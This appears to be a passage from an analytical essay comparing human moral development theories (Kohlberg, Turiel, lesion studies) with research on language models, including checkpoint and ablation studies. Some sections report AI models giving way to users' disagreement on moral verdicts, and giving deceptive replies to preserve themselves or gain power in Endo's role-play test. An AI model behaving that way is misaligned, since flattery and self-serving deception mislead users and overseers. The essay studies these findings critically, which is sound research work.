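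The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, but not all at once. The effect of the evil direction levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text. This is the same kind of explanation as the one from single words, and it doesn't require the traits to depend on each other. Their method only works on a model that can already write coherently, so it could miss a direction that formed earlier.

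The newest study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of training. It measures how firmly models hold to moral verdicts, not which moral distinctions they draw. In one case, someone bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

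The timing varied widely between models. K2-Horizon 3.7B already gave way at its first available checkpoint. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra probability of giving way rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced text containing instructions. Apertus 8B changed little until post-training. The timing in a single training run may therefore reflect that run's data more than moral learning in general. Models could still acquire moral distinctions in the same order at different times, as Liu and colleagues found for simpler skills.

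### What a better study would need

The easiest improvement would be to use several training runs, which the PolyPythias collection already provides. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on it for sentiment and several kinds of grammatical information, and the learning curves were largely consistent across seeds. They ran no moral probe, but adding one should take little compute, since Reblitz-Richardson's main experiments took about six hours on a laptop. The checkpoints would also have to be closer together than those of Liu and colleagues, who sampled roughly every 20 billion tokens, because all four of Reblitz-Richardson's onsets came within the first 13 billion.

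Researchers would also need to change how often particular words appear in the training data. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this to study how models learn facts, using OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion weights. When they removed documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris, the model learned fewer of those facts. When they moved such documents earlier in training, it learned more of those facts early. Learning of other facts hardly changed. They repeated each run because even identical data gave slightly different results. They also warn that removing many documents changes the frequency of other words, so small substitutions are safer.

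Reblitz-Richardson tried something similar on a small scale, training the step-1,000 checkpoint further on fables, on statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on Darwin's writing. Accuracy on moral words was almost the same in all three cases. But the extra training used only about two million tokens, a thousandth of what the model normally trains on in 1,000 steps, so the result can't show that moral text makes no difference.

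The test sentences also need to be matched for difficulty. To compare harm with custom, a researcher could write sentence pairs about hitting and pairs about table manners, and keep only sets on which a bag-of-words classifier is equally accurate. The researcher should also check that the fully trained model reaches similar accuracy on both sets. Otherwise, it will cross a fixed accuracy threshold earlier in training on the easier set.

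Finally, she should predict an order before looking, and choose a case in which the rival explanation predicts a different one. Suppose she thinks that understanding custom depends on understanding harm. She retrains a model ten times on text in which clear examples of custom are three times as common as clear examples of harm. The probability that harm still comes first in most runs might be 0.8 if she is right, but only 0.1 if frequency decides the order. That result would multiply the odds in favour of dependence by 8, whereas the order in OLMo-2 1B did not change them.

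## Allowing for objectives imposed from outside

Developers choose the text a model learns from and also decide what counts as a good answer, whereas in Piaget's and Kohlberg's accounts nobody sets the child a target. Snarey and Samuelson describe how, on this view, a child tries to fit a new problem into her existing way of thinking (assimilation) and, when that fails, changes her way of thinking (accommodation). Suppose a girl thinks fairness means an equal swap. Her small brother has nothing to swap for half of her sandwich, yet it seems unfair to let him go hungry. If she revises her idea of fairness, it is because the old idea no longer makes sense to her, not because someone has compared her answer with a sample stage 3 reply.

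Training also corrects a language model's errors, but other people supply the standard. In pretraining, the standard is whatever text comes next, which doesn't favour better moral reasoning. When a villain in a novel defends torture, the model reduces its error by predicting the defence, not by objecting to it. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction equally whether the speaker is a child who fears punishment, a trader who wants a fair deal or a judge who weighs rights.

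Post-training has a direction, set by what raters prefer. If they prefer replies that appeal to dignity and rights, such replies become more common, whether or not the model can identify what is wrong with simpler ones. Suppose that after pretraining a model continues the Heinz story with stage 2 reasoning 40% of the time and stage 5 reasoning 10% of the time, and that post-training changes these figures to 0% and 90%. The model could already produce stage 5 reasoning, and post-training only changed how often it did so, even though the model seems to have skipped stages 3 and 4. A researcher who wants to know what the model learned first should therefore look at checkpoints from pretraining.

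Setting a target from outside also doesn't determine how a model reaches it. Developers reward an answer, and training finds weights that produce it. One model might store phrases about dignity, while another might work out whom an action would wrong. So we can't tell whether a model is only imitating moral reasoning just from knowing that developers chose the target.

### Thirteen finished models

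Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that imitation best explains how finished models talk about morality. They put six dilemmas to 13 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. The dilemmas included Heinz's, the trolley problem and one about whether a doctor should tell the truth. The researchers asked for an answer directly, or told the model to reason step by step or to reply as a moral philosopher. A language model then assigned each of the more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages.

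It placed 86% of the answers at the top two stages, with 55% at stage 5 and 31% at stage 6. Kasat and colleagues compare this with a rough human distribution in which about half of responses are at stage 4 and about a fifth are at stages 5 and 6. Their human baseline comes partly from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about whom a driverless car should spare, which did not score people's reasons by stage. Still, stage 5 was also rare in the longitudinal and cross-cultural studies, so the contrast is probably real.

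Model size made little difference. The models' average stages ranged from 5.00 to 6.00, and size category (small, medium or large) explained only 5% of the variation in scores. Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Asking for a philosopher's answer raised the average from 5.20 to 5.61, but the change was not statistically significant.

Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that post-training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally leads people to talk that way. Part of their evidence is that the models reasoned at nearly the same stage about every dilemma, whereas people vary more. But Kohlberg required a true stage to hold across topics, so he would have hoped to find this consistency in a person. The models' choices did vary between dilemmas, as the choices of someone with a settled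 principle might well do. They almost always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas and almost always followed it in the doctor dilemma.

The researchers also found that reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated across all the models, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers linked to stage 3 or 4.

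A mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its choices could be the best evidence for imitation, because it compares the model with itself and doesn't depend on how the model learned. But it is hard to assign a stage to a choice. Kohlberg scored reasons because people at any stage can decide for or against stealing the drug. One of the paper's analyses treats breaking the rule as the principled choice, but a doctor who tells a patient the truth out of respect for her dignity is following a rule on stage 6 grounds. The mismatch would be clearer if a model said that any human life outweighs property, then said Heinz may steal for his wife but not for a stranger in the same danger.

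Kasat and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They can show a correlation with post-training, but not that post-training caused the pattern. Kohlberg's highest stages also resemble what post-training rewards, so the models might score high only because the scoring and the training favour the same language. The models that did the scoring had also been post-trained, and human scorers have not yet checked their scores.

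As a partial control, the researchers cite Qwen3-30B Coder, which had less moral post-training, and say that it scored lower. But its average of 5.33 is higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model closest to it in size. A model that had only been pretrained would have been the more useful comparison, but they didn't test one. Their figures for stage 4 are also inconsistent. Stage 4 accounts for 10% of answers in the overall table, but in the breakdown by model it appears in only two models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% overall.

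### From a missing path to imitation

The study compares finished models, so it has no data on how any of them changed during training. A small model is not an earlier version of a large one, so ranking models by size doesn't show how a model develops. The results don't rule out, for example, that an early checkpoint of Ministral 8B reasoned mostly about punishment.

But suppose someone examined the checkpoints and found that stage 5 reasoning appeared as early as stage 3 reasoning. They might be tempted to argue as follows.

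1. Anyone who really reasons at stage 5 has gone through the earlier stages in order.
2. This model has not.
3. So it does not really reason at stage 5 and is only imitating people who do.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is the claim that a language model was supposed to test. Anyone who uses that premise to disqualify this model must also disqualify every other possible counterexample, including a student who learned about rights at school without passing through stage 4, so nothing could count against the claim that the sequence is necessary.

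For the same reason, nothing could count as evidence that the sequence is necessary. Researchers who follow this rule reject every candidate, so they are certain to find no competent reasoner who skipped the sequence, whether or not it is necessary. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, however many models they examine.

Kasat and colleagues argue somewhat differently. They use Kohlberg's stages as a measure without claiming that the theory is true, and they rely on the mismatches as well as the lack of a developmental path. But they do say that genuine moral reasoning should develop with scale and approach the human distribution, and a competent reasoner with an unusual history would fail that test.

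Treating the 86% as proof that moral competence needs no sequence is the opposite mistake, because an actor who has memorised a speech about human rights would also score at stage 5.

### Testing competence without asking about history

To avoid this circularity, researchers need to define competence by what an agent can do now and set the test's pass mark before they learn how the agent was trained. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020) shows how such a test might work. Kohlberg associated his sixth stage with the question "What if everybody did that?" and looked for this reasoning in people's explanations, whereas this study looked for it in their judgments. In its main story, one person's use of a powerful new fishing hook does no harm, but the fish would run out if everyone who wanted the hook used it. Someone who universalizes should object more when many people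 want the hook than when few do, even if only one person ever uses it.

Children aged 4 to 11 heard stories with a similar structure, and their judgments followed a pattern similar to that of adults. Almost none of them could have given a stage 6 justification. Followers of Kohlberg could answer that judging this way is only part of stage 6. That is fair, as long as they don't exclude the children merely for being too young to have passed through the earlier stages.

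A test for stage 5 could use pairs of new cases. In some pairs, a relevant fact changes but the wording hardly does. For example, the druggist charges ten times his costs in one version and exactly his costs in the other. In other pairs, the facts stay the same but one version uses much loftier language. A competent reasoner should respond to the facts and ignore the loftiness. The researcher should also work out what the agent's stated principle implies for further cases and check whether the agent agrees. Kasat and colleagues suggest something similar, using dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the logically correct action.

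Wording needs this much care because it misleads people too. *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* (Berkowitz, 1981) reports an experiment by Moran and Joniak on the common finding that people prefer higher-stage arguments. When the experimenters worded the lower-stage arguments more elaborately, people preferred those instead.

The researcher could try the test on adults whom trained interviewers place at stage 5 and on actors who have memorised stage 5 answers to the standard dilemmas. If the adults pass and the actors fail, the test measures more than fluency, and she can give it to a language model. If the model passed, she would have good reason to credit it with the competence, even if its checkpoints showed no developmental sequence.

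### Training a model directly for stage 6

Endo (2026), in *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment*, trained models on stage 6 answers without any intermediate lessons. GPT-4o wrote 50 dilemmas, and an expert checked them. Endo collected each model's answers and had them rewritten to appeal to universal principles such as justice and dignity. He then trained GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models to imitate the rewritten answers and to prefer them to the originals.

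Two reviewers scored the models on 20 new dilemmas. The average stage rose in every model, from 4.5–5.1 before training to 5.6–6.0 after. Endo also gave the models 40 prompts that cast them in a role where they could deceive people to preserve themselves or gain power. A reply counted as deceptive if it went along with the request.

GPT-4o's deceptive replies fell from 25 to 5 out of 40 in Japanese, and from 18 to 9 in English. The larger Llama 3 model still gave 35 deceptive replies after training, and the smaller one gave 30. The larger Qwen3 model's deceptive replies rose from 9 to 15, but this increase could easily be chance.

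Endo concludes that GPT-4o internalized the principles, while Qwen3 learned to use ethical language to justify deception. The Qwen3 result is too weak to support much. The experiment does show that a higher stage score can accompany very different behaviour. All five models were taught stage 6 directly, so the lack of a sequence can't explain why only GPT-4o improved.

The training method might explain why GPT-4o differed from the other models. Endo trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, which he infers adjusted the whole model, whereas he trained only a small set of added weights for the others. GPT-4o had also produced the material it was trained on. Because the prompts invited the models to play a deceptive role, some of the apparent deception may have been compliance with the prompts.

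### Trying to move people up the stages

Psychologists had tried something similar with people decades earlier. In Turiel's *An Experimental Test of the Sequentiality of Developmental Stages in the Child's Moral Judgments* (1966), a few dozen boys of about twelve and thirteen heard arguments on both sides of moral dilemmas. The arguments were one stage below a boy's own, one stage above or two stages above, and a control group heard none. If people can only move up one stage at a time, arguments from one stage above should have the most effect.

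Turiel reported that they did. But Doornink (1972), in *A test of the effects of reinforcement and cognitive conflict*, points out that the final interview reused dilemmas from the first, so the boys may have changed their answers to those stories rather than their general reasoning. Berkowitz adds that there was little development. The boys who heard the higher arguments mostly stayed where they were while the control group slipped back, and Turiel counted the difference as a gain. If the treated boys stayed at an average of 3.0 and the controls fell from 3.0 to 2.8, this method would show a gain of 0.2 even though neither group's average had risen. The boys also had only one session, which is very little for a process that supposedly takes years. Turiel later criticised the study himself.

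Other experiments gave mixed results. Berkowitz describes one by Keasey in which arguments one stage above people's own worked best when they were retested a day later, but had no advantage after two weeks. In another, Berkowitz, Gibbs and Broughton had pairs of undergraduates discuss dilemmas five times over about two months. Students progressed most when their partner was about a third of a stage ahead, and less when the gap was two-thirds of a stage or more.

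Lawrence Walker's *The Sequentiality of Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1982) is more informative about order. About a hundred children in the fifth to seventh grades took part, and some heard arguments two stages above their own. These children advanced just as well as those who heard arguments one stage above, but they moved to the next stage rather than the one they had heard.

This is good evidence that the children were doing more than copying, but weaker evidence that the stages are separate parts of moral thought, because a child with a single growing ability might partly understand a difficult argument and then produce one of medium difficulty.

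Endo's models, in contrast, ended up close to the stage they were trained on, but they started near stage 5 and so had to move at most a stage and a half. For a closer comparison with Walker's children, a researcher could take a checkpoint that mostly gives stage 2 answers, train it only on stage 4 answers, and score it at frequent intervals. If stage 3 answers became common along the way, the model would be behaving like the children, even though its developers had chosen the target.

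### Children are taught too

Adults also set targets for children, so it is hard to dismiss language models just because developers set theirs. Kohlberg, in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971), recalls that his second-grade son did not want to be one of the "bad boys", meaning those who didn't put their books away and got yelled at. Direct teaching can also change moral judgments in experiments. Doornink reports that Bandura and McDonald changed children's judgments in 1963 by having them observe other people's judgments, and that a later team repeated the experiment and found the change lasted at least two weeks.

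Kohlberg replied that adults can teach specific beliefs, such as that eating pork is wrong, but that children work out basic principles for themselves. Values, he wrote, "originate inside ourselves as we process our social experience". When one of his sons was four, the boy refused to eat meat because he thought it was bad to kill animals. His parents argued that some killing is justified, but he remained a vegetarian for six months.

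The boy had probably heard from adults that killing is bad, but he applied the rule to a case they wanted to exempt, so he was not simply repeating what they had told him. But language models also apply what they have learned to new cases, as when they answer a dilemma they haven't seen before. Applying what one was taught to new cases therefore can't distinguish a child who constructs her morality from a model that is trained.

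A better candidate is that the boy could reject a correction he found unconvincing, whereas a model has no comparable way to refuse while developers are adjusting its weights. This difference may matter a good deal for whether we should call a model's values its own, but it doesn't show whether either learner has to learn one part of morality before another.

The two sides also disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Piaget criticised the sociologist Émile Durkheim for wanting teachers to impose rules, but Snarey and Samuelson point out that Durkheim thought teachers should explain moral rules and that children must accept them freely. By 1978 Kohlberg himself had decided that teachers may argue for particular values, as long as students help make the rules.

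### What a language model could refute

A language model that reached competence X without first having competence Y would refute the claim that no agent can do so, whoever set the model's objective. But no number of models could refute or confirm the claim that human children reach X through Y. Similarly, a pocket calculator refutes the claim that nothing can multiply without first learning to count on its fingers, but not the claim that children learn to multiply through counting.

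A language model would refute the claim about all agents only if it passed an independent test for X and its checkpoints showed that Y did not come first. Testing only the finished model can't establish the order, because the model may be able to reason at both stage 4 and stage 5, and its answers don't show which ability it had earlier.

The definition of X must also not include Y, whereas the definition of stage 5 largely includes stage 4. Studies of models that score at stages 5 and 6 therefore cover the end of Kohlberg's scale where a counterexample is hardest to find.

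A theorist faced with such a model could make the narrower claim that no agent who works out morality *for itself* could reach X without Y. This might be true, and it might exclude language models. But the theorist would have to explain how to recognise such an agent without checking whether it followed the sequence, or the argument would be circular.

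## Testing components by damaging or removing them

An engineer who wants to know whether a machine uses separate parts for two jobs can break a part and see which job it does worse. She doesn't have to know how it was built. Neuropsychologists reason about brain injuries in much the same way. They look for a dissociation, a case in which damage impairs one ability but spares another.

Suppose an interviewer asks two stroke patients Turiel's questions about hitting and table manners and counts how often each answers as healthy adults do.

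| | Typical answers about harm | Typical answers about custom |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 55% | 95% |
| Patient 2 | 95% | 55% |

Patient 1's results alone are a single dissociation. They do not show that his stroke destroyed a part of the mind that handles harm, because the questions about harm may have been harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who walks normally but cannot run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

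Patient 2 makes this explanation much less likely. If both kinds of question used the same ability and questions about harm needed more of it, damage that impaired her answers about custom should have impaired her answers about harm even more. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation, which researchers long treated as the best evidence for separate parts. Researchers also count a case as a dissociation when damage impairs both abilities but one far more than the other.

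The argument doesn't depend on whether either patient came to understand harm before custom, after it or at the same time. This kind of evidence could therefore support a component model even if people developed the components in no fixed order. But the evidence comes from adults, so it doesn't show whether the components were already separate in childhood.

### Double dissociations without separate parts

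In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) used a network that mapped written words to their meanings. One set of connections carried information from the letters towards the meaning. Another linked the units that represented meaning to "clean-up" units, which helped to complete a partial meaning. When Plaut removed connections from the letters, the network usually did worse on abstract words like "loss" than on concrete words like "cup". Removing clean-up connections usually had the opposite effect.

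Yet the network had no separate parts for abstract and concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up connections and depended less on the connections from the letters.

Random damage in either place could also produce either deficit. Malharin and colleagues found the same thing in a simpler network, at least for the connections between letters and meaning. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections. Most of these 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words.

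Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, regard such cases as the tails of a bell curve. Suppose brain damage to a single shared ability lowers scores on harm and custom equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 100 patients, about two will score at least 20 points lower on harm than on custom, and about two will show the reverse. A researcher who publishes only the most striking patient of each kind will report a double dissociation, although all 100 patients had damage to the same ability.

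In *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), Dunn and Kirsner question whether a double dissociation shows that a system has separate parts. Separate parts would explain the pattern, but that doesn't rule out other explanations. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes what happens when researchers systematically damage a simple electrical system, and argues that even when a system has real parts, double dissociations usually won't reveal what they are. In a house, for instance, a blown fuse might put out the oven and the hall light together, even though cooking and lighting are separate jobs.

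These objections show that a double dissociation doesn't prove there are separate parts, but it can still be evidence for them. Nick Chater, who rejects double dissociation as a general method for finding the structure of the mind, thinks researchers should judge each case on its merits. He points out that even a single dissociation can be informative. For example, some patients read familiar words well but have trouble with made-up ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

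Researchers can also reduce the role of chance by testing many patients with damage in the same place. In Malharin and colleagues' networks, damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. A pattern that regular is hard to attribute to chance, and Malharin and colleagues take it as a sign that the network had developed a partial division of labour.

But that division was between two sets of connections, and both kinds of word used both sets. Moral judgment could work the same way. Judging a punch may depend mostly on imagining pain, and judging table manners mostly on remembering local rules. Damage to imagination would then impair answers about harm, and damage to memory answers about custom. Patients would consistently show the double dissociation even though none of them had a part of the mind reserved for morality. To check this, a researcher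 could ask Patient 1 to imagine a toothache and Patient 2 to recall the rules of a card game.

### Psychopathic offenders and the two kinds of rule

The best-known clinical test of Turiel's distinction is James Blair's *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). Blair interviewed ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopathic offenders treated moral and conventional offences alike. Blair later found similar results in children with psychopathic tendencies.

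Several philosophers concluded from Blair's result that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts, but the result doesn't match Patient 1's pattern. A man who had lost his grasp of harm but kept his grasp of custom should say that hitting is fine once an authority allows it. Blair's psychopathic offenders made the opposite mistake, as Neil Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), by treating too many acts as wrong even when an authority allowed them. Prisoners who want to seem reformed might well condemn everything, even breaches of custom such as talking out of turn in class.

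In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) told 109 offenders that exactly half of the listed acts were moral violations, so that nobody could classify every act as one. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts.

Levy replies that this instruction also made the task easier, since anyone who was sure about some of the acts could use the quota to help sort the rest. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, which fits his suggestion that offenders could solve the task by reasoning about how other people use moral words. The part of the psychopathy score that measures shallow emotion and lack of empathy did predict worse performance. So Blair's finding could still be right about people with little empathy, though ten men are too few to establish it. The larger study does not support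 the claim that psychopaths in general cannot draw the distinction.

Blair's version of the interview also relied heavily on how serious people thought each offence was. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites an unpublished experiment by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, in which ordinary children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional offences by whether a rule mattered once the offences were matched for seriousness. This is hard to reconcile with Tisak and Turiel's finding about the stolen eraser and the pyjamas. If Fitton and Dowker are right, a patient who fails Blair's task may only have an unusual sense of how serious offences are.

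Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies of psychopaths that used this task and five other kinds of test. They tentatively concluded in 2013 that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgment are subtle, much subtler than their behaviour would suggest.

### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people who had acquired damage in adulthood to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead near the midline of the brain. They had largely normal intelligence, and earlier studies had found that such patients still know social and moral norms. But the six patients' families and a clinical interviewer described a marked loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

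The patients answered questions about 50 scenarios, as did 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Eighteen scenarios raised no moral issue. Another 11 involved harm at a distance, such as turning a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five. The other 21 involved direct personal harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The patients differed from the other two groups only on these personal scenarios.

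Even in the personal scenarios, the patients differed from the comparison groups only in hard cases. In eight of these scenarios, nearly everyone in the comparison groups rejected the act, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and so did all six patients. The other 13 pitted direct harm against the welfare of a larger group, and the patients' odds of saying yes to the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If healthy people said yes 40% of the time, the patients would say yes about 76% of the time.

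Koenigs and colleagues infer that the patients relied on explicit rules because they lacked the usual emotional reaction. The rules "don't harm people" and "save as many as you can" lead to the same judgment in the abandoned baby case but to different judgments in the bridge case. This explanation fits the results well, and general brain damage is an unlikely alternative because people with damage elsewhere answered like the healthy participants.

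The study still shows only a single dissociation, and healthy people also found the hard cases more difficult, taking longer over them. It supports a division between emotional reactions and deliberate reasoning. That division fits Haidt's emphasis on intuition but doesn't separate care from loyalty or harm from custom.

The wording of the question also matters. Koenigs and colleagues asked what people would do ("Would you … in order to …?"). In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both this question and "Is it acceptable to … in order to …?" Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. This is some evidence for Rest's separation of judgment from motivation. It also means that the prefrontal patients may have changed more in what they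 were willing to do than in what they thought was right.

Damage to the hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person, and were more emotionally aroused during the task. The two groups of patients differed from healthy people in opposite directions on a single measure, willingness to sacrifice. This resembles a double dissociation, but a double dissociation requires two abilities, each impaired by a different kind of damage, and opposite effects on one measure don't show that there are two separate components.

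### Disrupting a healthy brain for a few minutes

Transcranial magnetic stimulation can briefly disrupt a small area of a healthy brain by applying a magnetic field through the skull. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010), in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*, targeted an area above and behind the right ear that people use when working out what others believe and intend. MIT News reports that in one experiment, volunteers received the stimulation for 25 minutes before reading scenarios and rating the characters' actions. In the other, they received it while judging the actions.

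Both times, the volunteers relied less on what the characters had believed. The effect was most striking for failed attempts. Suppose a woman puts what she thinks is poison into a friend's coffee, but it is only sugar. Disturbing this area led people to judge such acts more permissible than stimulating a control site did.

This fits Cushman's model, in which one process judges wrongness mainly by intention. However, people also use this area when no moral question arises, so the stimulation may have disturbed a general ability to think about other minds that moral judgment draws on, just as judging a punch might draw on imagining pain. The finding isn't entirely stable, either. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, note that stimulating this area mostly changes judgments of attempted harm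 in some studies and of accidental harm in others.

In *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ* (2014), Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues came closer to a double dissociation by stimulating two brain areas and using two kinds of dilemma. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, stimulating the right temporoparietal junction made people less willing to sacrifice someone in impersonal dilemmas like the one with the diverted boxcar, and stimulating an area on the side of the right prefrontal cortex did the same in personal dilemmas like the one on the bridge. Both effects appeared with pulses 2.5 seconds into the decision, but the researchers tried four different moments, which made a difference at one of them more likely to arise by chance. Even if the result is reliable, it separates how people handle two kinds of dilemma about harm,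 and none of the four component models treats these as separate components.

### Switching off moral neurons in a language model

Brain injuries are rare and seldom confined to the area a psychologist wants to study. A researcher can switch off exactly the components she chooses in a language model, measure the effect, then restore them and try others, though she still has to decide which abilities to compare.

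*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes how Schacht and Lanquillon (2025) identified moral neurons and then switched them off. They called a neuron, a single unit of the network, moral if its activity differed between moral and immoral statements, and they used neutral statements as the control.

A neuron that responds to anything good or bad could pass this test. It would distinguish comforting a child from mocking one and not respond to a remark about the weather, but it might distinguish good table manners from bad just as strongly. Using only neutral statements as the control is like testing Patient 1 on harm and the weather but not on custom.

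Liga and colleagues added the missing comparison. They wrote minimal pairs of short phrases in which one phrase was better than the other by some standard. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs, and 227 met a rule the researchers set beforehand.

| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudential | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
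| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

The annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the pairs about the four other norms an average of 0.2. In most of the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed to matter as much as the intended one.

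The researchers tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 14 billion weights, on the pairs. They had each model continue phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". The score for each phrase was the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "right", minus that of 14 disapproving words, such as "wrong". The difference between the scores for the two versions measures how strongly the model's output favors the better one. The researchers also ran every phrase without "morally", in case some components respond to that word and not to the content.

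### The same heads for theft and bad manners

The main experiment tested attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. To measure a head's effect, Liga and colleagues ran the model on the worse version of a pair, replaced the head's output with its output from the better version, and recorded how much the score changed. They had already picked ten heads in each model that seemed to be moral, using a separate set of 73 moral pairs and 32 neutral ones.

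Raw effects were misleading. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the neutral ones, and the average effect across all heads was 2.25 times as large. A researcher with only the neutral pairs for comparison might have concluded that most of the model was devoted to morality. But the average effect on the moral pairs was only 1.03 times as large as on pairs about other norms, which also ended in "is morally".

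The team therefore calculated each head's share of the total effect. If e is the effect of head h on pair i, then

share of head h on pair i = |e| ÷ (sum of |e| over all heads on pair i)

Suppose the effects of all heads add up to 0.50 on a moral pair and 0.30 on an etiquette pair, and the ten chosen heads contribute 0.10 to the first total and 0.06 to the second. Their raw effect is larger on the moral pair, but their share of the total is 20% on both, so the ratio of the two shares is 1.

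The actual ratio, pooled over the 14 models, was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). So heads chosen because they seemed moral made as large a proportional contribution for prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence as for morality. Comparing the moral pairs with each of these norms separately gave similar results, which matters because etiquette is the closest of them to Turiel's conventional domain.

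To check whether the ten heads were just a poor choice, the researchers chose new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 1.04. They also chose heads using pairs about other norms, and these heads favoured such pairs by a ratio of 1.01.

### What the models lose without these heads

The researchers also removed the ten heads, replacing their output with its average, because a component can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. With "morally" in the prompt, the typical model lost 23% of its preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms. Removing a moral part should have had the opposite effect, with the larger loss on moral pairs.

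The heads also mattered for sentences the team had not written. These were 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a standard test of moral judgment for language models. Half described acceptable acts, such as teaching a huge dog to shake hands, and half described unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the two groups by 37 to 39% in the typical model, depending on the prompt. Removing ten randomly chosen heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

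Even "normative" may be too narrow a name for these heads. The researchers also wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a village raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. They seem to be part of a general mechanism for telling good from bad.

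This mechanism may not handle every kind of choice. When the models had to choose between two versions marked A and B, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any random set in only about half of the models. The experiment also leaves most of the models' preference unexplained, since about three quarters of it remained after the heads were removed.

### Knowing that something is a moral matter

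The models could nevertheless distinguish the standards. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then had them complete phrases like "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party is a matter of". Depending on the model, the annotators' chosen standard received the highest probability 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five.

To test whether the models use this information when they judge, the team identified the direction in each model's internal activity that makes it more likely to produce moral words. They did this for the eight models with up to 3 billion weights. In seven of the eight, removing this direction or replacing it with the direction for another standard weakened the model's preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11%. The preference on other pairs weakened less or not at all.

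This is a small single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require showing that removing the etiquette direction weakens verdicts about manners without affecting moral verdicts. Even then, the two directions might reflect differences in topic, since the moral pairs more often mention children, stealing and the like.

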